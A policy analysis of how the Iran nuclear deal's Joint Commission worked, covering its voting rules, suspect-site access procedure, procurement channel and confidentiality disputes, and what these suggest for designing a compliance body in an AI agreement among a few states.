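# The Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission and procurement channel as a model for an AI agreement among a few states

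## The Iran nuclear deal and the bodies that ran it

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, with six states and the European Union in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted sanctions in return. A committee of all the participants, the Joint Commission, oversaw the deal. It met in confidence, ruled on some of Iran's nuclear projects, reviewed sensitive exports to Iran, and took up complaints that a participant was not doing what it had promised.

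If a few states agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), one would eventually suspect another of cheating, and they too would need someone to judge the complaint. Much would depend on who heard it, what evidence they could see and what they could do about it. The Joint Commission is a possible model because it was small, worked in private and was made up of the governments that had agreed the deal. But the deal broke down, so anyone who borrows from it needs to know which parts failed and why.

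An AI agreement might well deal with hardware. AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models, and compute is the amount of calculation this work takes, or the capacity to do it. The most capable models need very large numbers of these chips. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them and customs officers can stop them, which is much harder to do with code or ideas. A small-club agreement is one in which a handful of states police one another through a joint body.

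### The 2015 bargain

Most of the deal concerned uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium in gas form. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a state with enough of them and a large stock of partly enriched uranium could soon produce the material for a bomb, whatever its intentions.

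Iran negotiated the deal with the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom), China, Russia, the United States and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, a group that diplomats call the E3/EU+3. Under the resulting *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran would for 15 years enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep its stockpile under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. For ten years it would have no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at its Natanz plant, all of them first-generation IR-1s. Iran also agreed to stop enriching uranium at its other plant, Fordow, and to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium.

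In exchange, the Security Council would end its earlier resolutions on the Iranian programme. The EU would terminate its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, which covered oil imports, banking, insurance and much else. The United States made a more guarded promise to "cease the application" of a list of sanctions. The administration could wait up to eight years before asking Congress for legislation to end some of them permanently.

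Iran first had to take the agreed steps, such as putting its surplus centrifuges into storage. Sanctions would be lifted on the day inspectors reported that the work was complete.

The deal's caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have run until January 2031, but the Security Council's role in it was due to end in October 2025. For the last five years, Iran would still have been bound by the caps, but the deal would have provided no UN penalty for breaking them. Drafters who want a penalty to back a limit for its full term need to give both the same end date.

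### Who found facts, who decided and who could punish

The negotiators divided the supervision of the deal among three bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites around the world, established the facts. The Joint Commission interpreted the deal and made decisions under it. The penalty for breaking the deal was the return of UN sanctions, which would happen through the UN Security Council.

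The IAEA's job was to measure and report. Iran accepted a long-term presence of inspectors, electronic seals and instruments that read enrichment levels continuously, and monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. Some IAEA findings had direct consequences. For example, the agency's report on Iran's first steps triggered the lifting of sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, also asked the agency's Director General to report at any time on a concern directly affecting Iran's commitments. The agency had no say over how the other participants responded to such a report.

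Much of that fell to the Joint Commission, which had eight members until May 2018: the seven states and the High Representative, who chaired it as Coordinator. The E3/EU+3 and Iran gave it sixteen functions, several of which involved granting permission. Iran needed its approval for the final design of the Arak reactor, for moving a new type of centrifuge to mechanical testing, and for any hot cell (a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material) larger than six cubic metres. The commission also reviewed proposals to sell Iran nuclear goods, discussed problems with the lifting of sanctions, and could advise when Iran and the IAEA disagreed about access to a site. Iran could bring complaints against the other members, and any of them could bring complaints against Iran.

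If the commission's procedure failed to settle a complaint, the complaining state could notify the Security Council. Earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This arrangement, known as snapback, could penalize only Iran. When Iran had the complaint, its remedy was to stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments, which weakened the limits the other states had bargained for.

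The 300 kg cap shows how work was meant to pass from one body to the next. Inspectors could weigh and sample Iran's uranium, but that did not always settle how much of it counted toward the cap. Uranium already made into reactor fuel could fall outside the cap, and for fuel made in Iran the commission had to judge, on technical criteria, whether anyone could readily turn it back into gas. The matter could go to the UN Security Council only if Iran was over the limit and the participants could not resolve it among themselves.

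The Joint Commission was a compliance body, meaning a standing body that receives complaints and information about how the parties are carrying out an agreement, works out what the agreement requires of them, and decides on a response. Both the accuser and the accused had seats on it, and it aimed for a settlement that each could accept. In a court, by contrast, the judges are independent of the dispute and their judgment binds the loser. The deal's closest equivalent to a judge was an Advisory Board that gave non-binding opinions and had three members, one from each side of a dispute and one independent.

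The IAEA's inspectors gather evidence and leave the consequences to others, but the agency also has a Board of Governors on which 35 countries vote. In September 2026 the board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, as The National reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The board's authority over Iran came from Iran's safeguards agreement, a legally binding agreement with the IAEA on inspections that was separate from the 2015 deal. So Iran answered to two compliance bodies at once, and the older one, the board, remained in place when the deal collapsed.

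### A political agreement with a binding resolution behind it

The JCPOA was a political agreement, not a treaty. The E3/EU+3 and Iran called their actions under the deal "voluntary measures" and called themselves participants, whereas states that join a treaty are normally called parties. The United States qualified its undertaking not to reimpose sanctions by referring to the respective roles of the President and Congress. The deal's form made it easier both to conclude and to leave, since President Obama did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires and President Trump could withdraw without any vote.

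Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted six days after the deal, put binding law around parts of this arrangement. To see which parts, one has to look at the verbs, because UN members must carry out the Council's decisions but not its exhortations. The Security Council "endorses" the deal, "urges" its full implementation and "calls upon" states to support it. It uses "decides", acting under the article of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and other measures short of force, for a narrower set of things:

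- the end of the earlier resolutions once the IAEA had reported that Iran's first steps were complete;
- the restrictions that stayed in place, including those on nuclear-related exports to Iran;
- the return of the old sanctions after a complaint, unless the Council voted otherwise;
- the expiry of the whole resolution ten years after the deal took effect.

On a plain reading, every UN member had to comply with the sanctions and export procedures, while Iran's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment remained a voluntary commitment that the Security Council had urged it to keep. Giving the penalty a firmer legal basis than the commitment it protected suited governments that wanted a credible threat without a treaty. A small group of states negotiating over AI could find itself in the same position.

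The negotiators also agreed that nothing in the deal sets a precedent for other countries or for international law in general, and the Security Council repeated this as one of its decisions. A government therefore cannot cite what Iran accepted as proof of what the law requires of another country, but the clause does not prevent anyone from copying a voting rule or a deadline.

### From 2015 to late 2026

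The deal came into effect on 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Security Council endorsed it. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps, and sanctions were lifted the same day. The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to reduce its compliance in May 2019, and that July it exceeded both the 300 kg and the 3.67% limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The E3 notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in serious breach, and UN sanctions returned a month later, as the EU's High Representative announced in the EEAS statement *Iran* (2025). On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired after ten years, a position Russia and China share, according to Shafaq News' *Iran declares UN nuclear resolution expired* (2025). The United States and Israel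 attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June a US-Iranian memorandum announced an end to the war and 60 days of talks on a nuclear agreement, but the ceasefire broke down within two weeks, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). On 12 November President Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. The Arms Control Association took this as a sign that he does not plan to focus on reaching one, in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

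The IAEA now knows far less about Iran's programme than it did under the deal. Its inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's last known stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of it is. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

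The Joint Commission has little left to interpret. The United States left in 2018, and Iran's foreign ministry considers all of the deal's provisions terminated, the German broadcaster DW reported. Security Council members disagree about whether the deal's penalty, the UN sanctions, is in force. Western governments hold that it is. Russia calls the sanctions' return illegal, and on 17 September 2026 it joined China in vetoing a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had formally existed for a year, but the Council never approved any members.

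## Who sits on the commission and how it decides

*Annex IV* of the deal, from the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), sets out the Joint Commission's rules in six pages. Each of the eight participants had one vote. If any member asked for a recorded vote, all members learned how each had voted. The members paid their own costs, and the annex did not provide for a secretariat.

According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, in practice a senior official from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) chaired the commission, and the members sent their political directors, who are senior diplomats ranking below ministers. Foreign ministers were also to meet at least every two years to review progress, and they too would decide by consensus.

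The High Representative served as Coordinator, convening the commission and passing notices between its members, and also represented the EU as a participant. The EU had its own commitments on sanctions and could vote on whether Iran was meeting its commitments. The only matter on which the EU had no vote was nuclear-related exports to Iran. The Coordinator forwarded export proposals and collected the replies, but only the seven states decided.

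### Sixteen functions

The commission's functions fall into five kinds.

| Kind of function | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve in advance | 8 | Iran needed permission to work with any foreign entity on uranium enrichment |
| Receive information | 2 | Iran told the members about planned projects at Fordow before they began |
| Consult, advise or assist | 4 | The members discussed obstacles to the lifting of sanctions |
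| Resolve complaints | 1 | A member could claim that another was not keeping its commitments |
| Set its own procedures | 1 | The members could adopt or change working rules |

The effect of a deadlock depended on what the commission was deciding. When Iran needed approval for a project, a single objection could stop it, so the consensus rule helped the states that wanted to restrain Iran. For example, Iran could not acquire certain explosive detonation systems, even for non-nuclear purposes, unless every member agreed. But the rule helped Iran when other members wanted it to do something, such as open a site, because Iran could refuse.

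The negotiators gave Iran some protection against indefinite delay on the Arak reactor. The commission would aim to review the final design within three months, and if it took longer, Iran could use the dispute mechanism. Most of the other approvals had no such time limit.

### Meetings and working groups

The commission was to meet every quarter. Any member could also request a meeting, which the Coordinator had to hold within a week. The deadline was three calendar days if the request concerned access to a suspect site, or if the Coordinator or any member considered the matter urgent. These deadlines mattered because they prevented the Coordinator, who chaired the commission and was also a party to the deal, from refusing a meeting. Observers could attend only if all members agreed.

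Much of the detailed work went to four working groups, which EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement* lists:

- The Procurement Working Group reviewed proposed exports to Iran. It consisted of the seven states, with the High Representative as Coordinator.
- The Sanctions Working Group included all the participants. It had 30 working days to settle a complaint that some remaining measure was blocking sanctions relief.
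- The Technical Working Group had a year to develop the criteria for leaving Iranian-made fuel out of the 300 kg cap.
- The Arak Working Group brought together the other participants to help Iran redesign and rebuild its reactor.

According to the EEAS, a representative of the High Representative coordinated all four groups. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, an essay for the UN's disarmament research institute, Mallard and Sabet (2021) write that some groups had co-chairs instead. Crisis Group quotes a chair's statement that names China and the United Kingdom as co-chairs for Arak. The two accounts are compatible if the co-chairs led the engineering project while an EU official organised the meetings.

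### Access to suspect sites

The negotiators made one exception to consensus, for inspections of places that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. Under Section Q of the deal's first annex, only the agency could start the process. The E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed on the following steps:

- **Before the clock starts.** The IAEA tells Iran why it suspects undeclared nuclear material or activity at a site, and asks for an explanation.
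- **Day 0.** If the explanation does not resolve its concerns, the agency requests access in writing and gives its reasons. Iran may propose another way to settle the question.
- **Days 1 to 14.** Iran and the agency try to agree on access or on an alternative.
- **Days 15 to 21.** If they fail, Iran consults the other members of the commission. If Iran and the agency still cannot agree, the members advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern, either by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight.
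- **Days 22 to 24.** Iran carries out those means.

The full process could take longer than 24 days. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the first exchange of questions and answers had no time limit. The text can also be read as setting no deadline for trying an alternative that Iran and the agency had agreed on, though the case could still go to the commission if the alternative failed to settle the matter.

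It was also unclear whether the commission's answer was binding. Its members would only "advise", but the next sentence of the deal has Iran implementing the necessary means within three days. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) concluded that the parties in the commission had the final say. *Inspections and Monitoring* treats the advice as a decision and suggests that defying it could have led to the return of UN sanctions. A drafter who wants a binding answer should use a stronger word than "advise".

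The Belfer guide concludes that the 24-day procedure would probably be fast enough to catch a secret enrichment plant but could easily miss small-scale work without nuclear material, such as weapons research or mechanical tests of centrifuges. It compares two earlier cases. Iran had more than six months to clean up the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge research site, before inspectors took samples there in 2003, and they still found particles of enriched uranium. They found no trace of nuclear activity at Lavisan-Shian, another suspect site, which Iran bulldozed in 2004 and replaced with a garden and a playground before letting them in.

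The procedure also relied on governments to share what they knew. According to the guide, most requests would likely begin with information from the CIA or another intelligence agency. A government might withhold that information to protect a source or to keep watching the site.

### Five votes out of eight

France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States together had exactly the five votes needed to prevail over Iran, Russia and China, so an abstention by any of the five would have had the same effect as a vote against. The commission had no quorum, so their opponents could not block a decision by staying away.

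This majority disappeared in May 2018, when the United States withdrew and stopped attending. The four European members, including the EU, still needed five votes, so they now had to win over Russia, China or Iran. Russia and China were unlikely to help. From May 2019 they were more understanding than the Europeans of Iran's gradual steps away from its commitments, according to *European performance*, an assessment by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael.

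The problem was that the threshold was a fixed number. Had the rule required a simple majority, four of the seven remaining members would have been enough, and the Europeans would have kept control. They could not easily change the rule afterwards, because changes to procedure needed consensus, including Iran's consent. Mallard and Sabet report that the remaining participants disagreed about whether the operating procedures needed revision after the American withdrawal.

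A fractional threshold carries a different risk: a group can gain control when an opponent leaves. If Russia had left instead of the United States, the five Western members could have won a simple majority vote with only four of their votes. Drafters can choose either rule, but they should work out how each possible departure would change the result before they sign.

There is no public record of a vote under Section Q, but one could have taken place without becoming public because the commission's decisions were confidential. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* warned that the public might never find out if Iran had limited inspectors' access.

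The best-documented access dispute of the period went instead to the IAEA's Board of Governors. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two locations for more than four months, as PBS's *Germany, France, U.K. press Iran to provide atomic site access* reported. The IAEA wanted to ask about possible nuclear activities there in the early 2000s, and Iran argued that the agency had no legal basis for inspecting the locations. The E3 took the dispute to the board. In June 2020 the board adopted the first of a series of resolutions calling on Iran to satisfy the agency's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran and the agency then agreed on access in August, and the commission's members praised the agreement when they met the following week, EA WorldView reported.

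The Europeans may have preferred the IAEA's board because they were one vote short in the commission. Russia's representative to the IAEA was already warning that even a board resolution could be counterproductive, but no country had a veto on the board. The IAEA also had its own rights of access under its agreements with Iran, which Section Q expressly left intact. Section Q had little chance of working after February 2021, when Iran stopped the agency's additional monitoring under the deal.

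### What the commission decided

The commission first met on 19 October 2015, the day after the deal took effect, according to *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), a chapter in a book on international courts. Several of its known decisions date from the few weeks before sanctions relief began in January 2016. Iran had to be within the deal's limits by then, and some remaining problems were preventing this.

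The EU later released eight of the commission's documents, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017). In one decision, the members agreed that waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium did not count towards the 300 kg cap if Iran could not recover the uranium, provided that Iran built no plant to recover it for 15 years. Another decision allowed Iran to send abroad partly made fuel plates for its Tehran research reactor and take them back in batches of no more than 5 kg of uranium oxide. Iran could receive a new batch only after inspectors had verified that the last one had been made into finished fuel or targets for the reactor.

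The commission also let Iran keep using 19 hot cells and shielded cells larger than the deal's limit of six cubic metres. The three largest were about 47 cubic metres each, nearly eight times the limit, calculated from the dimensions in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016). Iran could use the cells only for listed purposes, mainly to process medical or industrial isotopes, and the IAEA had to keep verifying this. In another *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) of the same date, the members approved Iran's plan to move its heavy water in excess of 130 tonnes out of the country.

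Similar questions arose after sanctions were lifted. In December 2016 the members agreed not to count low-enriched uranium that Iran had irradiated in the Tehran reactor, as long as it stayed above a set level of radioactivity for 15 years. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) excluded uranium stuck in a powder plant's equipment if Iran could not recover it.

For most of these decisions, the members relied on the last and vaguest of their sixteen functions, to "consult and provide guidance on other implementation matters". They described the results as a common understanding of what the deal already required, but critics considered them exemptions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) cited a senior official who said that without the commission's action, some Iranian facilities would not have complied in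 time for sanctions relief.

Both views are partly right. The waste and fuel decisions came with conditions that made the uranium hard to use, and any agreement with numerical limits will need rulings on what counts toward them. But the governments that made these rulings all had a strong interest in the deal taking effect, and under the consensus rule no one outside the group had a say. Members with a general power to give guidance can use it to relax the limits if they all want to.

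The Arak redesign moved more slowly. Chinese and Iranian companies signed the first commercial contract on 23 April 2017, and the commission's members welcomed it two days later. They were still expressing support for the project in September 2020. The public record does not make clear how far the commission got with its own review of the final design.

After the American withdrawal, the members could still agree on statements and assignments. World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* (2019) reported that in June 2019 they asked experts to find practical ways for Iran to export enriched uranium and heavy water. Iran exceeded the 300 kg cap on enriched uranium the next month. On 1 September 2020 the remaining members, including China and Russia, agreed that the United States was no longer a participant, according to Agence Europe's *Joint Commission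 confirms that United States is no longer a participant state*. Talks on an American return were also held within the commission in Vienna from April 2021, but they failed.

By August 2025 China was telling the Security Council, in a letter quoted in PIR Center's *JCPOA at a Deadlock* (2025), that the commission "cannot effectively work" without the United States. China had a reason to say this because it was arguing against the return of sanctions, but the commission's record after 2018 largely supports the claim. The remaining members could agree on a common position about the United States, but not on a way to bring Iran back within the deal's limits.

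### Consensus or majority

Consensus had advantages for a group like this. Iran would have been unlikely to join a body in which five Western votes could rewrite its commitments, and rulings it had accepted were more likely to be carried out. The early decisions show that consensus can also be quick when every member wants the same result by the same date.

A consensus rule lets the state under suspicion block a finding against it. Mallard and Sabet, writing about a possible zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, discuss requiring consensus among all the members except the accused, but they expect that even this would make parts of the system unworkable. The Iran deal supports this expectation, since Russia or China could have blocked a decision even if Iran had no vote. Mallard and Sabet would have technical bodies such as the IAEA determine whether a state has complied.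 The member states would then decide together on any penalty, either by consensus or by a qualified majority, which requires more votes than a simple majority.

Section Q was a narrower compromise that let the commission decide by majority vote only where delay could destroy evidence. The vote settled whether inspectors got access, not whether Iran had broken the deal. That limit seems sensible, and a suspicious state gives up less than it would under majority rule on every issue. But majority voting does little to reassure a state that can already see it will be outvoted, or the other side if one departure could end its majority.

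### A chair with a stake in the outcome

Iran challenged the Coordinator's neutrality in August 2025, as the E3 prepared to bring back UN sanctions. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, sent a letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, which was published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Araghchi objected that Kallas had called for "ending Iran's nuclear programme", although the deal allowed Iran to have one. He wrote that this put the EU's role as an "unbiased and objective Coordinator" into serious question. He also accused the EU of failing to condemn the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and of breaking its own promises on sanctions.

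Part of the quarrel was over how often the dispute mechanism had been formally used. According to Araghchi, Kallas had counted only two uses, one by the E3 in January 2020 and one by Iran that July. He said that Iran had already used it in May 2018. The count could matter because the Coordinator, who chaired the commission, had no power to rule on the dispute but could still be cited as evidence. In a letter of 8 August 2025, which the UK government published, the E3 had cited a statement by the Coordinator as confirmation that they activated the mechanism in 2020.

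The EU continued to act in both roles. In June 2025 Kallas and the E3 ministers issued a joint statement on Iran (EEAS, *Statement by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Four days later an EU ambassador addressed the Security Council on behalf of Kallas as Coordinator (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2025). The day after the E3 notified the Council, Kallas agreed with them that Iran had been failing to meet the deal's terms "for quite some time", but urged everyone to use the next 30 days for diplomacy (Agence Europe, *Return of sanctions linked to nuclear programme*). When UN sanctions returned, Kallas said that "as Coordinator" she had made intensive diplomatic efforts "together with the E3", and announced that the EU would restore its own sanctions (EEAS).

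The EU says it did what the deal provided for: it met all its legal obligations on sanctions relief and, as Coordinator, took steps on Iran's complaint as well as the E3's. Annex IV does not require the Coordinator to be neutral, and Iran had accepted a chair who was also a participant. But Araghchi had a point about the structure, because Iran could bring a complaint against the EU, and the EU would then have chaired the meeting that considered it.

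A chair from among the parties had practical advantages. The EU had led diplomacy with Iran since 2006, had staff to run the meetings, and could talk to both Tehran and Washington after the United States left the deal. Iran still found the channel useful after Araghchi's letter. Iran Daily's *EU urged to honor JCPOA role amid snapback push* reported that he and Kallas agreed to continue their consultations. An outside chair would have needed the trust of all the parties and access to their confidential information, and might have had less influence over any of them.

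The export rules took a middle course by having the Coordinator run the process without a vote. Extending that rule to every decision would have removed one conflict of interest. But without the EU's vote, the Western states would have had only four of seven votes from the start, one short of the five required for decisions on access to suspect sites. Negotiators who want a non-voting chair therefore have to decide on that before they set the size of the majority. They could also have someone other than the chair keep the register of complaints, and let a deputy from another side preside when the chair's own government is a party to the dispute.

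## Keeping the commission's work confidential

Paragraph 3.4 of Annex IV set the general rule that all the Joint Commission's work was confidential. Members could share it only with one another and, where appropriate, with observers, unless the commission decided otherwise. Export proposals instead came under "the confidentiality procedure of the UN", because governments submitted them to the Security Council, which also made the final decision on them. The UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016) set out the practical arrangements for the Council's part.

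The commission worked by consensus, so any member could keep a document secret by refusing to agree to its release. The European External Action Service's text of the annex sets no date for making papers public and no penalty for leaks. The same confidentiality rule covered both what diplomats said in meetings and the decisions they reached, which caused most of the trouble in 2016.

### Protecting export proposals

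A company that wanted to sell sensitive goods to Iran had to let seven governments see details of the product, the buyer and the intended use. Some of those governments had companies of their own in the same business. The Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* (2016), dated 1 September, addressed this problem in five short paragraphs. It protected the information in a proposal, along with the supporting documents and anything the exporting state added later. The participants had three main duties:

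- They had to take the "necessary steps" under their own laws to prevent unauthorised disclosure, including physical security where appropriate.
- They could not take commercial advantage of the information, and had to respect the owner's proprietary rights.
- The Coordinator had to mark the material "PWG in Confidence" before sending it on.

A last paragraph left in place any further protection under a participant's national law.

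The Statement did not list who could read a proposal. Under the working arrangements that the JCPOA Joint Commission approved in January 2016, the IAEA also received proposals for goods meant for Iran's nuclear programme. Each of the seven governments applied its own rules. The participants did not agree on a common level of security clearance, a duty to report leaks or a way to investigate them. If a rival obtained an exporter's designs through the group, the exporter had no remedy under the Statement.

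Governments could also protect what they knew about a buyer. A state that rejected a proposal was supposed to give the commission relevant information about its reasons, subject to the need to protect confidential information. It could therefore block a sale because of secret intelligence without revealing the source. But the exporting state might then not learn what it would have to change for a second attempt to succeed.

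### What the public could see

The commission usually issued a statement after it met. A typical one, from 13 December 2017, named the chair, gave the rank of those attending, and said the meeting had been an opportunity to address nuclear commitments, sanctions and procurement (Joint Commission, 2017). The statements could be more specific when a member wanted something on the record. Iran called a meeting in January 2017 because the US Congress had extended the Iran Sanctions Act, and the press release recorded an American assurance that the extension would not affect sanctions relief (Joint Commission, 2017).

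The commission also had to report on exports to the Security Council every six months. In the second half of 2016, the Procurement Working Group met six times and received five proposals from two states (Joint Commission, 2016). It had recommended three for approval and was still reviewing the other two. Such totals showed how much states used the channel without identifying a buyer or a product. The diplomat who led the Council's work on Resolution 2231 published separate reviews, the first of which was *Six-month report of the Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016).

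Governments needed to know how the procurement channel worked to use it, so the commission asked the Coordinator to publish an application form, a model end-use certificate, explanatory notes, a set of questions and answers, and the Statement on Confidentiality. It did not ask the Coordinator to publish the group's internal working arrangements.

By the summer of 2016, the public could download the form for selling a machine tool to Iran but could not find out whether uranium waste counted toward the 300 kg cap. The IAEA's reports did not provide this information either. According to Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, an analysis for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, the agency stopped giving figures for Iran's monthly enrichment output and current stock of low-enriched uranium once sanctions relief began.

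### The dispute over unpublished decisions

In July 2016 a member of the commission gave an early public hint. Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, Vladimir Voronkov, told the news agency TASS that uranium found in pipes and other equipment had put Iran over the 300 kg limit, and that the commission needed to deal with it.

On 1 September the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by the former weapons inspector David Albright, reported that the commission had "secretly exempted" some Iranian stocks and facilities from the deal's limits before sanctions relief began. Its sources were officials from several governments involved in the negotiations. Albright would not name them, and Reuters could not independently verify the claims (*‘US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran’*, 2016).

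The institute listed uranium waste, 19 large hot cells and excess heavy water that Iran was storing in Oman under its own control. It also reported that the commission had written off some uranium enriched to nearly 20% as unrecoverable laboratory contamination, though the institute did not know how much. The institute objected partly to the secrecy itself. It argued that because the deal was a public document, there was no good reason to hide rulings on what it meant. In January, the Obama administration had told Congress about the main decisions in confidence.

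The American government replied the same day at a State Department (2016) briefing, where spokesman John Kirby said the commission had given "guidance" on carrying out the deal and had not loosened any of Iran's commitments. On the hot cells, he pointed out that the deal expressly let the commission approve larger ones, but he would not confirm the number. When reporters asked whether the commission had granted exemptions, he said its work was confidential and he was not privy to it.

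Kirby had more difficulty with the uranium. He said Iran had never held more than 300 kg of "usable" low-enriched uranium, meaning material it could enrich further. A reporter then read out the relevant paragraph, which covers uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in other chemical forms" and does not contain the word "usable". Kirby could not say where the distinction came from. It probably came from the commission's unpublished decision on waste, which depended on whether Iran could recover the uranium. That decision would have best supported his case, but the secrecy rule kept him from citing it.

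A week later, Clawson (2016) noted in *Obama Team Makes Defensible Actions on Iran Look Suspicious* that the administration had disputed only the word "exemptions", not the reports of what the commission had allowed.

### The release of the documents

Pressure to publish the commission's decisions grew in December 2016. The incoming Trump administration reportedly intended to release them, and senior Democratic senators also supported publication, according to The Weekly Standard's *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*. On 21 December, Federica Mogherini, then the EU's High Representative, had eight documents sent to the IAEA, which published them two days later as *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Her letter did not explain the timing, according to VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*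 (2016).

Iran's foreign ministry put seven of the documents on its website the same day. It wanted to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016). Besides the disputed rulings, the documents included a method for assigning enrichment capacity to different types of centrifuge and working rules for the groups on procurement and sanctions.

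The table gives the main rulings on Iran's limits, including one from January 2017. The hot-cell volumes follow from the dimensions in the decision.

| Subject | What the commission agreed | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium in waste | It does not count toward the 300 kg cap if Iran cannot recover it | More than 100 kg of waste when the deal was concluded |
| Fuel for the Tehran reactor, enriched to nearly 20% | Unfinished plates go abroad and return in batches; Iran keeps finished fuel radioactive | 5 kg of uranium oxide per batch; at least 1 rem per hour at one metre |
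| Hot cells and shielded cells | Iran may keep using 19 cells above the 6 cubic metre limit | Two of about 16 cubic metres, three of 47, six of 12 and eight of 9 |
| Heavy water | Iran moves any excess abroad to await sale | Everything above 130 tonnes |
| Uranium stuck in a powder plant | It does not count once Iran has flushed the equipment | Reportedly 100 to 200 kg; up to 120 days for the work |

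The figure for waste comes from RFE/RL (2016) and appears to be the weight of the waste, not of the uranium in it. The institute did not know how much uranium the waste contained, but one official told it that the amount would have put Iran over the cap.

The documents confirmed most of what the institute had reported, though "exemption" fits some of the rulings better than others. It describes the hot-cell decision poorly, for the reason Kirby gave, but fits the waste decision better, because the cap covered uranium in every chemical form. On heavy water, the JCPOA Joint Commission called for an "expeditious" sale but set no deadline and no limit on how much Iran could hold abroad. Even though it could keep heavy water abroad, Iran slightly exceeded its heavy-water limit twice in 2016. The second time, inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*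 (2016).

The technical disagreement was about the word "unrecoverable". The institute argued that separating low-enriched uranium from such materials is usually straightforward, and that a government rushing to build a bomb might do it even if it would never be commercially worthwhile. The 15-year ban on building a recovery plant meant that other states could treat construction of one as a warning sign, but the uranium remained in the materials.

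The powder-plant decision was stricter, and the public saw it almost at once. The JCPOA Joint Commission approved it on 10 January 2017. Iran would feed depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, through the equipment until the material coming out was no richer than natural uranium. It would then dilute the enriched uranium this washed out. Once inspectors had verified the flushing, whatever remained in the equipment would no longer count. The next day the EU sent the IAEA a ninth document, which was probably this decision, given the timing.

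Albright could now comment on the wording itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* said that trying to dilute the material was better than what was done with the waste, which Iran had not had to dilute at all. It also asked why the commission still banned a recovery plant if flushing worked. This debate was better than the one in September, when neither side could quote the text.

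The commission did not routinely publish its decisions, however. Bauer and Clawson wrote that, according to informed observers, it had made many other decisions that remained secret. Media reports first disclosed a plan to let Iran import 130 tonnes of natural uranium. The Financial Tribune then quoted Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, as saying that the commission's members had agreed to it.

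### The case for secrecy

Private talks let governments explore a compromise before committing to it. An Iranian diplomat could discuss a 15-year ban on recovery plants, and an American could discuss hot cells eight times the normal limit, without opponents at home attacking a proposal the commission might never adopt. A government can also correct a mistake more easily if it does not have to admit it publicly.

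These are good reasons to close the meetings but weaker reasons to hide the results. When a reporter asked Kirby for the rationale, he said only that diplomatic discussions are generally confidential unless all parties agree otherwise. Iran's foreign ministry was also willing to publish rulings that placed conditions on Iran, which suggests that saving face mattered less than the rule implies.

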